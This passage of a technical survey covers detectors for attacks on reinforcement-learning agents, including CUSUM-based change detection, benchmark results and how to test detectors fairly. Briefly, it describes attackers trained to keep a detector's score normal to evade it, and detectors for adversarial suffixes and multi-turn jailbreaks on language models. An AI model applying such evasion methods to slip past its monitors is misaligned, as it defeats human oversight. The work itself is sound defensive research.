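Itkin also measured how much accumulation helps in practice, though on the different problem of finding where a language model starts to make things up. At one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), a linear detector without accumulation took 30.8 tokens on average to react, while a recurrent network combined with CUSUM took 11.5. Of the 19.3 tokens saved, a better score accounted for 12.9 and accumulation for 4.5, and the rest was within noise. These averages include only the onsets that each detector caught,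 31% for the linear detector and 24% for the network with CUSUM, so part of the difference may come from which onsets they missed.

### Run lengths side by side

Quality-control handbooks tabulate the average number of steps until an alarm. The figures below, from the statistics software maker JMP, are for a Shewhart chart with a threshold of three standard deviations and a CUSUM with a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. Both detect shifts in either direction.

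| Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |

CUSUM is about four times as fast for a shift of one standard deviation, even though it raises fewer false alarms. These figures include the step of the alarm, so the detection delay is one step less. The figure of 10.4 steps is below the 12.3 that the formula gives for an average run length of 465. The formula leaves out terms that matter when run lengths are short, so it is better for comparing designs than as a strict minimum.

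CUSUM's advantage disappears for large shifts. After a shift of three standard deviations, each step has a 50% chance of crossing the Shewhart threshold, so detection takes two steps on average. The CUSUM total grows by about 2.5 per step and must reach 5, so detection usually takes two or three steps. A designer who expects both subtle and blatant attacks can run the two rules together, provided they are calibrated as a combination.

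Both charts in the table raise too many false alarms for most agents. With an average run length of 465, about 35% of clean 200-step episodes would contain a false alarm. Reducing that share to 1% requires an average run length of about 20,000, which for a one-sided chart means a Shewhart threshold of about 3.9 or a CUSUM threshold of about 8. At these thresholds, CUSUM would take about 16 steps to detect a one-standard-deviation shift, while the Shewhart chart would take about 520 and would miss the shift in about two-thirds of 200-step episodes.

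*Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide to another statistics program, SigmaXL, points out that such tables assume the shift begins at the first step and the clean mean and standard deviation are known exactly. Neither assumption is likely to hold in practice. Agents also violate the theory's more basic assumptions.

### Where agents break the assumptions

Neighbouring scores are correlated. Suppose each clean score has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, and the correlation halves with every further step. The variance of a long sum is then three times what it would be if the scores were independent. To keep the same average run length, the CUSUM threshold must be roughly three times as high, which roughly triples the delay. Smoothing the scores before adding them up creates the same kind of dependence, so designers should usually choose either smoothing or summing.

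Theoretical predictions of detection delay can be inaccurate when scores are strongly correlated. Itkin's learned score had a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring tokens. The measured delay was 11.5 tokens, whereas the formula for independent steps predicted 5.9 and the standard correction for dependence predicted about 126.

When clean scores drift during an episode, a small, lasting error in the clean mean does little harm to a Shewhart chart, but CUSUM adds it up. If clean scores late in an episode average 0.7 instead of 0, a CUSUM with a slack of 0.5 gains 0.2 per step on average and reaches a threshold of 8 after about 40 clean steps. Calibrating per time step, as described earlier, is therefore especially important for CUSUM.

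CUSUM is designed for attacks that continue once they begin, so it can be slow to detect intermittent ones. Suppose an attacker strikes on one step in ten and raises the score by five standard deviations each time. With a slack of 0.5, each strike adds 4.5 to the sum on average, and the nine clean steps that follow subtract up to 4.5. The sum therefore has little steady upward drift and reaches 8 mostly through chance fluctuations, typically after dozens of steps. The Shewhart chart with a threshold of 3.9 has about an 87% chance of catching each strike, so it usually raises the alarm at the first one.

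Rani and Franceschetti adapt their Q-value test for intermittent attacks and prove that the learning time it needs grows at the best possible rate. This is a long-run result, like their guarantee of eventual detection.

An unknown attack may affect the score differently than the designer planned for, or may change its spread instead of its mean, so no single fixed slack suits every case. In benchmark tests, covered below, CUSUM performs much worse than its optimality would suggest.

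### Remedies

A window-limited test estimates the attack's effect while the agent runs. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) combines CUSUM with an estimate of the new distribution from a sliding window of recent data. For a normally distributed score, the detector could estimate the shift as the average of the last 20 values, δ̂, and add δ̂(z − δ̂/2) to the running total for the next score, z. The estimate must not include z, because a chance fluctuation in z would then shift the estimate toward itself and inflate the evidence for an attack. A longer window makes the estimate less noisy but slower to adapt, because just after onset the window contains mostly clean scores.

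E-detectors require much weaker assumptions about the clean distribution. They replace the likelihood ratio with an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value in clean data is at most 1, whatever happened at earlier steps. For a score u between 0 and 1 whose clean average never exceeds 0.1, one choice is

E = 1 + (u − 0.1)

The detector then updates a total, R:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁)Eₙ, with R₀ = 0

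In clean data, R grows by at most 1 per step on average, so a threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 steps. This recursion has the same form as the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, an alternative to CUSUM that adds up the evidence for every possible starting step instead of keeping only the largest value.

If an attack holds u at 0.9, each E is 1.8 and R passes 10,000 after 15 steps. The guarantee doesn't require independent steps, but at every step the average clean score, given everything that came before, must be at most 0.1. If that average drifts, the designer must set the limit to its highest value, which makes the detector slower.

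Another approach, called whitening, is to remove the predictable part of each score before adding it up. A dynamics model does this for states by subtracting its prediction from each one, and a good model's errors depend on one another far less than the states do. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, subtracting half the previous score leaves independent remainders, so the standard run-length tables apply again. But whitening does not recover the lost speed, because a constant shift produces one large remainder at onset and smaller ones afterwards, each carrying only a third as much evidence as an independent score would.

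### From adapting to raising an alarm

The idea of monitoring an agent's experience for a change in its environment comes from research on learning in changing conditions. In 2006 Bruno da Silva and colleagues proposed context detection for an agent whose environment switches between several sets of rules, such as traffic patterns at different times of day. Their method keeps a model of each known context, tracks how well each model predicts what happens, and creates a new one if they all predict poorly. In 2021 Lucas Alegre, Ana Bazzan and da Silva combined learned dynamics models with a CUSUM-type test to detect context changes quickly while limiting false alarms.

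Both methods help the agent adapt to the new conditions. An attack requires a different response, because an agent that treats false readings as a new context will learn to act on those readings.

### Teams of agents

Kiarash Kazari, Ezzeldin Shereen and György Dán developed two detectors for teams of agents that share a reward. The attacker controls the actions of one agent, the victim, either directly or by falsifying what it observes. The other agents monitor the victim's actions, so the detectors still work if the attacker controls everything the victim perceives and does.

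#### The 2023 detector: a windowed average

Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that choose from a short list of actions. Each agent uses a recurrent neural network to predict the probabilities of a teammate's next action from its own observations. The researchers trained these networks on 20,000 clean episodes after fixing the agents' policies. The score for an observed action a is

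z = log(p(a) / p_max)

where p_max is the probability of the likeliest action. If the predicted probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the likeliest action scores 0 and the least likely scores −1.95. Low values are suspicious here, so an agent raises an alarm when the average over a window falls below a threshold.

The tests covered two battles in the game StarCraft II, a hunting game called Tag, and a food-gathering task on a grid. One attack used actions chosen by reinforcement learning to minimize the team's reward. The other falsified the victim's observations to produce similar behaviour. When the score was averaged over the whole episode so far, the AUROC for telling attacked from clean episodes was between 0.979 and 1 for the action attack. For the observation attack, it was 0.999 in both battles, 0.960 in Tag and 0.873 in food gathering.

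In the larger battle, which could last 150 steps, the mean delay was under ten steps with almost no false alarms. It rose, but to no more than about 20 steps, when the attack began at a random step in the first half of the episode. For the action attack, the clean steps before onset diluted the average. Short windows needed a very low threshold to keep false alarms to 1% of episodes, which also made detection slow.

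Kazari and colleagues also used knowledge of the detector to train attackers to keep its score normal. In most tasks, these attackers had to do less damage to avoid detection. In the food-gathering task, however, one attacker did as much damage as the unrestricted attack, and the detector caught it in only about 20% of episodes. The researchers suggest that teammates may see too little of what the victim sees, or that the task may depend on such precise cooperation that a small change ruins it.

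#### The 2025 detector: a two-sided CUSUM

*Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) extends the method to continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joints. Each observer predicts a normal distribution over the teammate's d action values, including how those values vary together. The score is the log of the ratio of the density at the observed action to the highest density, which equals minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance between that action and the predicted mean.

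If the prediction is correct, this score has a mean of −d/2 and a variance of d/2, even though the predicted actions change from step to step. CUSUM needs this stable mean. In the four test environments, the average clean scores were −2.010, −2.490, −4.441 and −0.508, against theoretical values of −2, −2.5, −4.5 and −0.5. The scores are still not independent, so the optimality proofs don't apply.

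The detector keeps two sums, one for scores above the mean and one for scores below it. With four action values, the mean is −2 and the standard deviation is 1.41. If the slack is 0.5, an action that scores −6 adds (−2 + 6)/1.41 − 0.5, or about 2.3, to the lower sum. The upper sum can catch an attacker whose actions match the predictions too closely.

Each attack ran for 500 episodes in each of four environments. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package together. In Tag and World Comm, a team pursues an opponent, and in Pistonball, ten pistons move a ball. "Learned" is an attack trained to minimize the team's reward, "random" picks actions at random, and "gradient" makes small harmful changes to normal actions. The two adaptive attacks also try to keep the detector's score near its average when there is no attack. Each cell gives the AUROC for whole episodes, followed by the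 team's average reward.

| Attack | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – (−12.7) | – (101.8) | – (37.6) | – (228.6) |
| Learned | 0.996 (−107.6) | 0.993 (64.9) | 0.995 (26.7) | 0.999 (83.1) |
| Random | 0.995 (−75.6) | 0.843 (68.1) | 0.677 (30.4) | 0.997 (202.1) |
| Gradient | 0.674 (−42.7) | 0.653 (90.4) | 0.884 (34.7) | 0.581 (215.1) |
| Adaptive 1 | 0.929 (−96.9) | 0.988 (65.1) | 0.992 (27.8) | 0.907 (95.5) |
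| Adaptive 2 | 0.954 (−89.6) | 0.968 (69.2) | 0.912 (30.1) | 0.876 (139.3) |

The detector caught the most damaging attack almost perfectly in every environment. With very few false alarms, its mean delay in detecting that attack was under five steps, although this average excludes episodes where it missed the attack.

Kazari and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. In World Comm, the random attack lowered the team's score by 7.2 points, two-thirds as much as the learned attack, but the AUROC for detecting it was only 0.677. In Multiwalker, the gradient attack did about a third as much damage as the learned one, and its detection AUROC was 0.674.

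The study also compared CUSUM with a windowed average of the same score, which isolates the benefit of accumulation better than most published results do. CUSUM's AUROC was clearly higher in 13 of the 20 combinations of attack and environment, lower in four, and nearly the same in three. Its mean AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the windowed average. The largest gain was for the random attack in Multiwalker, where the AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.995.

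The result depends heavily on the slack. For the same attack, the AUROC was 0.85 with a slack of 0, 0.99 with a slack of 0.5, and 0.55 with a slack of 1. The main results use a different slack for some environments, from 0.05 in Pistonball to 0.75 in Tag. The chosen values were usually the best or close to the best of the three tested. As with AD³, tuning the detector this way requires examples of attacks.

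Modelling how the action values vary together also improved detection. A version that treated them as independent had an AUROC of 0.73 for the random attack in Multiwalker and close to 0.5 in Tag and World Comm. In 16 of the 20 combinations, the new detector beat an adapted version of the 2023 detector, which divided each action value into intervals. The older design did better against gradient attacks in Tag and World Comm, probably because a small change can push an action into a different interval.

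In a related paper on games, *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*, Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán (2025) study attackers who optimally balance damage against detectability. They prove that a generalized CUSUM is asymptotically optimal against these attackers and test it on a traffic-routing game.

### Attacks on language-model input

Two 2026 papers apply CUSUM to attacks on language models. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for adversarial suffixes, text an attacker adds to a request to make the model ignore its safety training. They accumulate the model's uncertainty about each next token, using the operator's fixed instructions as clean data. On the older model LLaMA-2-7B, the AUROC was 0.88, and 79.6% of alarms fell inside the suffix. Their main tests use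 a slack of zero, so the sum has no downward drift in clean text and long harmless prompts are more likely to cross the threshold. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, accumulate a risk score over the turns of a conversation. On average, their system raised the alarm 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model would have complied with a harmful request, with false-positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. They attribute most of the early warning to a component that simulates how the conversation might continue, and credit CUSUM mainly with reducing false alarms.

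## How to test a detector fairly

Tuning a detector on examples of attacks, as Kazari and colleagues did with the slack in their CUSUM, can make it look better than it would be in use. Other test designs inflate results in ways that are harder to notice, for example by counting ordinary changes during an episode as detections.

### The order of a test

1. Train several policies with the same method, then stop all learning.
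2. For each policy, record separate groups of clean episodes to fit the detector, calibrate it and test it.
3. Choose the attacks and their strengths from their effect on the agent, before looking at any detector's scores.
4. Fit each detector, set its threshold and change nothing afterwards.
5. Run every test episode twice from the same random seed, once clean and once with an attack that starts at a known step.
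6. Compare the two runs.

A threshold set on the test episodes will always seem to give the right false-alarm rate on them. When Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors, they used different random seeds to generate each group of clean episodes, which kept the groups separate. They included all ten policies in each environment, however well each performed.

They also treated each policy as a single observation when calculating uncertainty, because episodes from the same policy share its behavior and the detector fitted to it. Results can differ greatly between policies. In HalfCheetah, a detector of unfamiliar state-action pairs had an average AUROC of 0.877, with a 95% interval from 0.798 to 0.938. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.11 between policies, so testing only one policy could have made the detector look nearly perfect or mediocre.

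### Choosing the strength and applying the attack

The strength of an attack can determine how well a detector scores. In one test in *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues multiplied every change in a simulated lander's state by a constant. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when the constant was 1.15 and 0.927 when it was 2.2. A researcher who sees such figures before choosing the attack strength can pick one that makes a favoured detector look better.

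The later study measured the effect of each fault before running any detector. Using one pilot policy and twenty random seeds, it measured, for example, how far a fault moved the readings from those of the matching clean run. It then set five strengths for each fault, at roughly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect that fault could produce. It excluded a fault from an environment if the effect could not be controlled, for instance because a stronger setting sometimes had a smaller effect. Only four of the nine faults qualified in all six environments. Out-of-date readings, among the hardest faults to detect, were excluded from four of the six. The study's main averages therefore leave this fault out and probably look better than averages over all nine faults would.

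Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), who introduced DEXTER in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, chose noise levels that reduced reward by about 1%, 25% or 50%. Lost reward is a good scale for attacks because it measures damage. However, they measured it on agents trained with the noise. An attack test should measure it on the deployed agent, which has had no such training.

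Attackers trained to evade a particular detector, like some of those in Kazari and colleagues' tests, need access to its scores. Tests with such attackers are valuable, but their results should appear separately from comparisons at fixed attack strengths.

The onset of an attack or fault can be fixed or random. Mittag and colleagues started every fault a third of the way through the episode, which gives each detector the same time to respond. Nasvytis and colleagues chose a random step more than five steps from either end of the episode, which covers more stages of the task but sometimes leaves little time for an alarm. Either method works if the researchers record the onset and report how many steps remained after it.

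Whether the attack happens while the agent is running matters more. *OOD-RL-Bench* applies four of its nine faults, such as a stuck actuator, during the run because they change where the agent goes. For the other five, including noise and out-of-date readings, it records a clean run and edits the readings afterwards.

Attacks on observations should also be tested with the live method. In the corridor example, an edited recording would show the agent in cell 1 but keep the action it chose for cell 4. The recording would leave out the consequences of the false reading, which can make the attack harder to detect, but the mismatch between reading and action can make it easier. Three of the four faults behind the later study's main results are edits of this kind, so its figures are only a rough guide to performance against attacks.

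### Comparing scores at matched times

A score that only counts steps ignores the readings, so it can't detect anything. Yet if a researcher compares scores from after the attack starts with scores from before it, every later score is higher and the AUROC is a perfect 1. Choosing the start at random doesn't help, because the attacked steps still come after the clean ones.

A detector's scores often drift during an episode, and the matched-time comparison in *OOD-RL-Bench* removes the advantage this drift can give. It computes the AUROC between the scores after onset in the attacked run and the scores at the same steps in its clean twin, the run with the same seed and no attack. With 500 steps and an onset at step 166, each set has 334 scores. A detector that outputs only the step number produces the same 334 scores in both sets, so its AUROC is 0.5.

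The calculation compares each attacked score with all 334 clean ones, not just the one from the same step. Drift after onset can still make the two sets harder to tell apart, but it affects both, so it can't create the appearance of detection.

In a live test, the attacked and clean runs diverge after the attack begins, so the same time step no longer corresponds to the same state in both. Comparing the runs therefore measures the combined effect of the false readings and the agent's actions in response to them.

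The correction changed the score most for a detector based on Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar stretches of behaviour move apart. Its average AUROC over the nine faults was 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared steps before and after onset, but only 0.539 when they compared steps at matched times. For PEDM, the average fell from 0.935 to 0.874.

A null test shows where the difference comes from. The researcher takes a clean run, pretends that an attack started at step 166 and compares the scores before and after that step. Since nothing happened then, an average AUROC far from 0.5 is a sign of drift. The Lyapunov detector's clean-run AUROC of 0.81, mentioned earlier, came from this test, and five of the other seven detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68. Kernel density estimation averaged 0.376, which means its scores tended to fall during an episode, so a before-and-after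 comparison would make it look worse than it is.

The benchmark also calculates an AUROC adjusted for drift by subtracting the null AUROC from the before-and-after AUROC and adding 0.5. This correction is inadequate because AUROC can't exceed 1, so the effects of drift and detection aren't additive. PEDM's averages, for example, would give less than 0.80 by this formula, well below its matched-time result of 0.874. Mittag and colleagues use the adjusted figure only as a diagnostic.

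In the later study, eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and the researchers' own, "detected" the invented attacks in clean runs to a statistically significant degree. Mittag and colleagues also checked that detectors could still detect real attacks after matching. They randomly swapped the labels "clean" and "attacked" in blocks of 25 steps and recalculated the AUROC, repeating this 1,000 times. Every detector did significantly better with the true labels than with the swapped ones.

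Two quicker checks can catch errors in the test code. An attack of zero strength should reproduce the clean run exactly, and shuffling the recorded actions should not change the scores of a detector that ignores actions.

Choosing the direction of a detector's score after seeing the labels can also inflate AUROC, even at matched times. Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, because an anomaly might lower the score instead of raising it. No detector can then do worse than 0.5. If a useless detector's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the reported value averages 0.54. It is better to build both directions into the score beforehand, as the per-time-step calibration does by taking an absolute value.

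Outside a simulator, researchers cannot rerun an attacked episode exactly as it would have gone without the attack. They can instead compare the detector's scores with its scores at the same steps of other, unattacked episodes. This controls for drift but adds the normal variation between episodes.

### Missed attacks

Mean delay depends heavily on how researchers treat attacks that never trigger an alarm. If they exclude these attacks, a detector that immediately catches the most obvious tenth of attacks and misses the rest has a mean delay of zero. In Itkin's test on language models, the delay was 11.5 tokens with missed attacks excluded. When misses and early alarms counted as the longest possible delay, the detectors' averages were 56 to 66 tokens.

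There is no standard delay penalty for a missed attack. Mittag and colleagues count the steps left after onset, while Nasvytis and colleagues count the full length of the episode, even if the anomaly began near the end, so delays from the two papers are not comparable. Both penalties also grow with episode length, so a detector that misses a third of attacks looks slower in longer episodes.

*Empirical Transfer Operators and Finite-Sample Change Detection for Noisy Expanding Interval Maps* (2026) averages delay over the detected changes and reports the number of misses separately. This is simple and lets readers apply their own penalty for misses.

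Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, borrow a method from medical research, where a study may end while some patients are still alive. Similarly, if an episode ends 8 steps after onset without an alarm, the researcher knows only that the delay would have been longer than 8. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of attacks still undetected after t steps as

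S(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ)

The product covers every delay tⱼ ≤ t at which an alarm occurred. dⱼ is the number of alarms at that delay, and nⱼ is the number of episodes that had lasted that long without an earlier alarm. The mean delay is the area under S.

Suppose a detector raises alarms in two of four attacked episodes, after 5 and 10 steps, and the other two episodes end without an alarm, after 8 and 20 steps. S, the estimated fraction of attacks still undetected, falls from 1 to 3/4 at step 5. At step 10, one of the two remaining episodes has an alarm, so S falls to 3/8. The area under S up to step 20 is 5 + 5 × 3/4 + 10 × 3/8 = 12.5 steps. Averaging only the detected attacks gives 7.5, and treating each miss as an alarm at the end of its episode gives 10.75. Even 12.5 underestimates the mean delay, because S is still 3/8 at step 20.

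The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that an episode's remaining length is unrelated to how long detection would take. Attacks can violate this assumption by making the agent crash. If the agent crashes before an alarm, the method treats the crash as if the recording had stopped, even though the operator would consider the detector to have failed. Such crashes should therefore count as misses, whatever method produces the mean delay.

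### Alarms before onset

*OOD-RL-Bench* measures delay from the start of the attack to the first alarm at or after that step, so a detector whose alarm is already on when the attack starts has a delay of zero. A detector that flags each clean step independently with 5% probability has a 99.98% chance of raising at least one alarm in the 166 steps before the attack. In deployment, that alarm would have stopped the agent before the attack began.

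Researchers have counted early alarms in several ways. Itkin treats them as misses. *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* (2025) counts them as false alarms, along with any alarms in runs without a change. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how many alarms came before the change and how many were repeats after the first correct one. In its tests, a more sensitive setting detected changes sooner but produced substantially more early and repeated alarms. Repeated alarms matter if the agent keeps running and a person has to deal with each one.

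If the first alarm stops the agent, an early alarm ends the test of that episode. The researcher should report how many episodes ended this way and calculate delay from the rest.

### The delay that chance would give

A detector that flags 5% of steps at random would have a delay of about 20 steps and almost never miss a 334-step attack. In the later study, where nearly every detector had this false-alarm rate, ten of the fifteen had a mean delay of more than 20 steps, even though all fifteen had an average AUROC above 0.5. The ten slower detectors' false alarms probably came in clusters with long gaps between them, whereas random alarms are scattered, so one usually comes soon after an attack starts.

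*OOD-RL-Bench* tested eight detectors on out-of-date readings. The fastest had a mean delay of 72.6 steps but an AUROC of 0.533, barely better than chance. Flagging 1.4% of steps at random would give about the same delay. The detector with the highest AUROC, 0.697, had a mean delay of 322.8 steps out of a possible 334, so it hardly ever raised an alarm.

The researcher can also apply the null test to delay by counting the steps from the invented onset to the first alarm in each clean twin. If the average is 60 steps in clean runs and 50 in attacked ones, most of the apparent speed is due to chance. Unlike the figure of 20 steps, the clean-run average accounts for clustering in the detector's false alarms.

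Comparing the delays of two detectors also requires equal false-alarm rates. Itkin first set every threshold to give the same average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm. *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (2025) gave its detectors about a 5% chance of a false alarm within 2,000 observations. At a constant rate, that means an average run length of about 39,000. A detector that independently flags 5% of steps could also be listed as "5%" in a table, but its average run length is 20.

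Short episodes make the average run length easy to underestimate. A detector with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step has a true average run length of 1,000. In 200-step episodes, only 18% of clean runs have an alarm, and in those the first comes after about 97 steps on average. Averaging only those runs would make the run length look ten times too short. Kaplan–Meier gives about 181, because there is no data beyond step 200. Itkin joins the clean recordings, restarts the detector after each alarm and divides the total length by the number of alarms, which would give about 1,000 for this detector. The result is most meaningful if the false-alarm rate stays roughly constant, so the share of clean episodes with an alarm is needed as well.

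### Whether the alarm came in time

Per-step AUROC measures how well a score separates attacked steps from clean ones, but not whether an alarm came in time to save the episode. For example, if an attack lasts 334 steps and makes a lander crash 60 steps after onset unless somebody intervenes, an alarm after the crash is too late, even though the attack is still running.

Detector A gives its highest score when the attack starts and normal scores afterwards, as might happen with a constant shift. Only one of the 334 attacked steps stands out, so its AUROC is about 0.50. But a threshold just above the clean scores would trigger an alarm immediately and save the lander.

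Detector B's scores are normal for 100 steps and then exceed every clean score. Its AUROC is 0.85, but the lander crashes before the alarm.

Majadas and colleagues use ROC curves to show the trade-off between true and false positives. If the curves are calculated over single steps, they don't measure timing. Neither does another common measure, the false-positive rate at a threshold that catches 95% of attacked steps. A defender who has never seen the attack also couldn't set that threshold.

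A more useful test starts with a deadline, the last step at which a response still prevents serious harm. In a simulator, researchers can find the deadline by repeating the attack and triggering the response 10, 20 or 30 steps after onset, until the response no longer prevents that harm. *Time Series Change Point Detection with Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses a time window after each change and counts any alarm outside it as false. For an attack detector, the window can sensibly end at the deadline, though an alarm after the deadline should count as late instead of false.

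Every attacked episode then has one of four outcomes: the alarm comes before onset, in time, too late or not at all. Out of 100 episodes, the counts might be 3, 80, 10 and 7. A mean delay could hide the 17 episodes in which the alarm came too late or never came.

The final test is to connect the alarm to the planned response and measure the agent's return with and without the detector, in both clean and attacked episodes. Both kinds of episode matter because a defence can do more harm than the attack, as Mohan and colleagues found in LunarLander.

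### What to report

A report on a detector should give at least these figures for each type and strength of attack:

- the share of clean steps flagged, the share of clean episodes with an alarm, and the average run length, with the number of clean episodes tested;
- the number of attacked episodes with an alarm before onset, in time, too late or not at all, and the deadline used;
- the median and 90th percentile of the delay, the rule for missed attacks, and the delay to the first alarm in clean twins;
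- the matched-time AUROC and the AUROC of the null test;
- the return lost to the attack without a detector, the onset, the episode length, and whether the attack ran live;
- the number of policies, with an interval that reflects the differences between them;
- the time needed to score one step, since a detector that can't keep up with the agent adds to the delay.

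## Measured delay and accuracy by type of attack and fault

Published tests on deliberate attacks report few figures for delay or accuracy, and they usually omit delay. Researchers have measured delay more thoroughly for faults such as noisy sensors and stuck actuators. A designer therefore has to combine attack tests, which show whether false readings raise the detector's score, with fault tests, which show how soon the detector raises an alarm.

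### The nearest-centroid detector under attack

Majadas and colleagues tested their detector in a 10×10 grid, mountain car, Acrobot and cart-pole, where a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. They trained the grid agent with Dyna-Q, which stores a value for every state and action, and the other agents with DQN, which estimates those values with a neural network. They used the four attack strategies described earlier, with two weightings of the multi-objective attack, for a total of five settings. Each attack changed the state in one of six predefined ways. In the grid, a change moved the reported position by at most one cell in each direction.

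The strategically timed attack struck when the gap between the best and worst actions exceeded 0.3, and the Q-value attack struck when the highest Q-value exceeded 1.4. Every reward in mountain car is −1, so a true Q-value can't be positive, and the researchers probably rescaled the values before applying these thresholds. Anyone repeating the test should check the scale.

The table gives the accuracy they report with 1,024 clusters when each cluster's radius serves as its threshold.

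| Attack | Grid | Cart-pole | Mountain car | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Strategically timed | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Q-value | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Multi-objective, low weight | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Multi-objective, high weight | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

Accuracy here probably means the share of attacked steps that the detector flagged. Averaged over the four environments, accuracy was lowest for the uniform attack, at 0.77, and highest for the multi-objective attacks, at 0.87 and 0.88. A multi-objective attacker learns which changes push the agent off its usual path, and the agent then produces transitions unlike those in the clean data. The other attackers choose their changes at random, and some of those changes barely affect the agent's path.

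The uniform attack may also be harder to detect when it repeats a change. An attacker that picks one of six changes at random at every step repeats its previous change about 17% of the time. Both states in the transition are then wrong by the same amount, so the move between them can look legitimate. This could explain why the detector missed 16% of uniform attacks in the grid but none of the others, though Majadas and colleagues did not test this explanation.

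Accuracy averaged 0.97 in the grid, where the centroids amount to a list of known moves, and 0.69 in mountain car. The researchers attribute the low accuracy in mountain car to the changes being small and the environment having only two readings. The largest change is about nine times the typical clean distance, so the detector probably missed mainly the smaller of the six changes. The changes in Acrobot are also small, but they affect six readings at once and their effects add up.

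Detection also depends on when in an episode the attack occurs. Clean episodes begin in varied positions, so a falsified transition near the start is more likely to resemble a legitimate one. The Q-value attack occurs mostly near the goal, where clean episodes vary less.

Majadas and colleagues also calculated AUROC using one threshold for all clusters instead of a separate radius for each. AUROC generally rose as they increased the number of clusters from 64 to 256 to 1,024. With few clusters, many clean transitions lie far from any centroid and look like attacks. With 1,024 clusters, AUROC exceeded 0.8 in the grid and cart-pole, and for the Q-value attack it did so in all four environments. It was lower for the uniform and strategically timed attacks in mountain car and Acrobot.

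The two sets of results conflict for the strategically timed attack in Acrobot. The radius rule flagged every attacked step, yet this attack had one of the weaker AUROCs there. If a rule catches every attacked step and flags a share f of clean steps, the AUROC must be at least 1 − f, so an AUROC of 0.75, for example, would mean that the rule flagged at least 25% of clean steps. This calculation is only a guide, because the radius rule and the AUROC use different thresholds, but it suggests that the radius rule also raised many false alarms.

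Some of those alarms may have been reasonable. A single false reading distorts both the transition that ends in it and the next one, which starts from it. If only the first is labelled as attacked, an alarm on the second counts as false. The same problem arises with multi-objective attacks, because their victims continue to produce strange transitions after the attacker stops. This may explain why Majadas and colleagues describe these attacks as generally easier to detect but also conclude that complex attacks are harder. Such an attack is easy to notice, but if the detector is scored on single steps, its alarms after the attack count as false.

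#### What the attack results leave out

The accuracy table does not include false-alarm rates. Even at the lowest accuracy, 0.61, the first alarm would come after an average of 1.6 attacked steps if steps were independent. But the radius rule may flag more than a third of clean steps, so it would probably have stopped the agent before the attack began.

Majadas and colleagues do not report a delay in steps either. They plot the distance to the nearest centroid over time, and it rises visibly after the onset of every attack, most of all for the multi-objective ones. Each point is an average of 1,000 transitions, which covers at least five episodes of mountain car and at least 33 in the grid. If an attack raised the distance by a fixed amount, the average would show only a tenth of that rise 100 steps after onset. The plot is good evidence that attacks raise the average distance, but it can't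 show whether an alarm would come in time within one episode.

The tests also include no comparison with other detectors on the same attacks, except in the 3×3 grid example. They support the idea that a falsified transition tends to lie further from clean data, but they don't show that distance to the nearest centroid is the best way to measure this.

### Other measurements on attacks

The clearest measurements of detection delay for deliberate attacks come from the team detectors described earlier. Excluding missed attacks, the two-sided CUSUM of Kazari and colleagues took under five steps to detect the most damaging attack, and their 2023 detector took under ten in one battle. Both detectors monitor a teammate's actions, so these delays are a poor guide to the delay for a lone agent whose detector monitors states.

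*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) reports per-observation errors for a detector that decides when the agent should use a cleaned-up observation. In most tests, its F1 score was above 0.94 and it missed fewer than 4% of attacked observations. In two others, false positives lowered the F1 score, though the detector missed only 0% and 1% of attacked observations. If misses were independent, a detector with a 4% miss rate would miss all of the first three steps of a continuous attack less than once in 10,000 attacks. The actual delay could be longer, because an attack that fools the detector once may well fool it again on the next, similar observation.

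Some papers from 2026 use similar terms for different quantities. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* measures delay in episodes, after changes to the rewards or the colours of landmarks, while the agents are still learning. When the rewards changed, the delay varied widely between random seeds. Rani and Franceschetti's "detection efficiency" is the number of samples the agent must learn from before it can detect an attacker who has learned from a given number of samples. This describes preparation for an attack, so a detector that needs few samples could still be slow to detect an attack once it begins.

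None of these tests gives a single agent's detection delay in steps at a stated false-alarm rate. A designer who needs that figure has to use results from tests on faults.

### Nine faults in a lunar lander

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on one trained LunarLander agent. They fitted the detectors on 30 clean episodes and tested them on 20 episodes of each of nine faults. Every fault began at step 166 of 500, which left 334 steps for an alarm.

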